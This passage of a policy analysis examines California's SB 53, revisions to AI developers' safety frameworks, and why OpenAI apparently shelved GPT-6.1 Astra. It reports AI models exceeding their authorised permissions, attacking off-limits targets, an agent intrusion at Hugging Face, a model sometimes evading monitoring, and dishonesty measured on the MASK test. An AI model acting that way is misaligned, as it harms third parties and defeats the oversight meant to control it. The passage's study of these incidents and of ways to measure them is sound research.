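The law also doesn't require the full list of changed commitments that Zhu looked for. A company can give an honest reason for revising its framework without one. Several of the documents he studied, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, are voluntary. Anthropic's separate compliance framework does come with a list of changes, covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. But the first three versions were no longer on Anthropic's portal when Zhu collected his documents, so he couldn't check the list against the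 texts.

In the June 2026 entry, Anthropic wrote that it had revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers can't tell from this whether the threshold became easier or harder to reach, so they need the texts themselves. The change may be the same narrowing that Mowshowitz noticed by comparing Anthropic's other documents.

Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and its direction. This seems a modest improvement to SB 53. A developer already has to know what it changed to justify the revision, and regulators could check the list without judging whether the changes were wise.

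### How far to trust the revision figures

Zhu relied heavily on AI to classify the changes. A version of Claude helped with the first round, and Claude models carried out the later checks. Zhu was the only person who coded the changes by hand, and he had also written the rules and decided the disputed cases. Anthropic makes Claude and is one of the companies studied, which is another reason to want independent human coders.

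The AI coders agreed well on whether a change was material, but less well on whether a company had announced it. Zhu measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. When two other Claude models classified a sample, they scored about 0.6 against his final decisions on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even a tentative conclusion.

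Most of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced, and they had a limited effect on the strict rate. For that sample, the rate was 58% using Zhu's classifications, and 52% and 55% using the two models'. As Zhu rechecked his classifications, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the overall strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The finding that companies leave many changes unclear is therefore more reliable than the estimate of how many they omit completely. Zhu has published his documents and classifications, so other researchers can repeat the work.

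### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer gives up more by holding back a product than by publishing a document. On 28 September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

This is some of the best evidence that an AI developer will accept a commercial cost for safety. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 only six days earlier, so OpenAI was holding back while a close competitor moved ahead. It is unclear how much OpenAI gave up. It could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun releasing at the start of the month. An agent that exceeds its permissions might also have driven away business customers, so holding back may have been in OpenAI's commercial interest too.

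OpenAI's published standards could have influenced the decision. Its voluntary framework calls for safeguards against misaligned models, and its compliance document rules out releasing a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. In September, the Midas Project was also accusing OpenAI of not publishing the risk tiers it had promised. Releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its authority would have made OpenAI's position in that dispute harder to defend.

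The standards gave OpenAI's leaders a reason to stop, but neither document sets a rate of disobedience at which the company must withhold a model. The leaders could have judged the remaining risk acceptable, as they did when they released GPT-6 Astra despite evidence that it could sometimes evade monitoring.

OpenAI's treatment of earlier models suggests that the July intrusion at Hugging Face mattered more. In July, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which often went after off-limits targets when tested without its usual safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, never did so. Later that month, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for what sounds like the same kind of failure as Sol's.

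If the failures were comparable, OpenAI had become less willing to tolerate them between July and late September. The intrusion is an obvious reason, because it showed that an agent ignoring its limits could damage another company. However, OpenAI may not have known Sol's result when it released that model, and the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed may have been different or more serious.

Legal pressure was also growing. California announced its formal investigation in September, and another incident involving a newly released model would have given investigators more evidence. California didn't sue until November, too late to explain the decision, but OpenAI's lawyers could have seen the risk of a lawsuit earlier.

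Publicity could have had a similar effect without any legal threat, since customers and employees had also read about the intrusion. The effect of publicity is hard to separate from the effect of the intrusion itself. OpenAI's leaders would have learned about the failure even if the public hadn't, and they might have become more cautious. Or they might have fixed the immediate fault and released the next model on schedule.

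Internal records could help distinguish these explanations. If published standards drove the decision, the safety panel's recommendation should cite a requirement that OpenAI had set before it saw the test results. If legal exposure drove it, the important documents would be lawyers' advice, which a court would probably keep confidential. Several reasons could also have been necessary, in which case crediting just one would make little sense.

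### Dating the change

The order of events in 2026 is only weak evidence of what SB 53 has achieved. The law took effect in January. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February, then voluntarily kept its Mythos model from the public in April. OpenAI's pauses in training came in August, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Most of the costly restraint followed the July intrusion, but the Mythos decision shows that a company could hold back a model without a public disaster prompting it.

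In a few cases, the content of a framework points more directly to the influence of regulation. Google added harmful manipulation to its framework, which matches one of the risks in the EU Code. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but changed this to at least every twelve. According to Zhu, the company gave "regulatory obligations" as the reason in its list of changes. Both SB 53 and the Code require a yearly review, so Microsoft appears to have lowered its promise to the legal minimum.

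xAI's framework became vaguer in a similar way. It had previously required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. That was a low standard, but anyone with the results could check it. In June 2026, xAI replaced it with general criteria for deciding whether each risk was acceptable. The new wording resembles the Code's approach to acceptable risk, though xAI didn't explain the change. If it was trying to satisfy regulators, the result was a promise that fits the rules better and tells outsiders less.

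SB 53 leaves researchers without a good comparison group, and the other regimes don't provide one either. New York and Illinois will mostly add duties for companies that California already covers. In Europe, companies chose whether to sign the Code, so signatories and non-signatories probably differed from the start.

Looking for a change within each company would be more promising. Anthropic searched 141,000 old test logs for intrusions, which suggests that developers keep enough records to measure earlier conduct. A researcher could apply the same definition of a serious breach, and the same method of detecting it, to logs from before and after each event. Suppose they found 30 breaches per 100,000 test runs in late 2025, 29 in the first half of 2026 and 12 after July (invented figures). The intrusion, or the attention it attracted, would then be a more likely cause of the improvement than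 SB 53.

Using the same detection method throughout matters because a company that improves its monitoring will find more breaches even if its models behave no worse. The researcher would also have to account for changes in the models and tests, since a more capable agent may be better at escaping and a harder test may give it more reason to try. The researcher could do this by running old and new models on the same tasks, each under the safeguards the company used when it released that model.

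Outsiders can't carry out such a study with the documents that SB 53 makes public. The METR staff working inside Anthropic may have enough access to attempt one there, and a regulator could ask other companies for the same figures.
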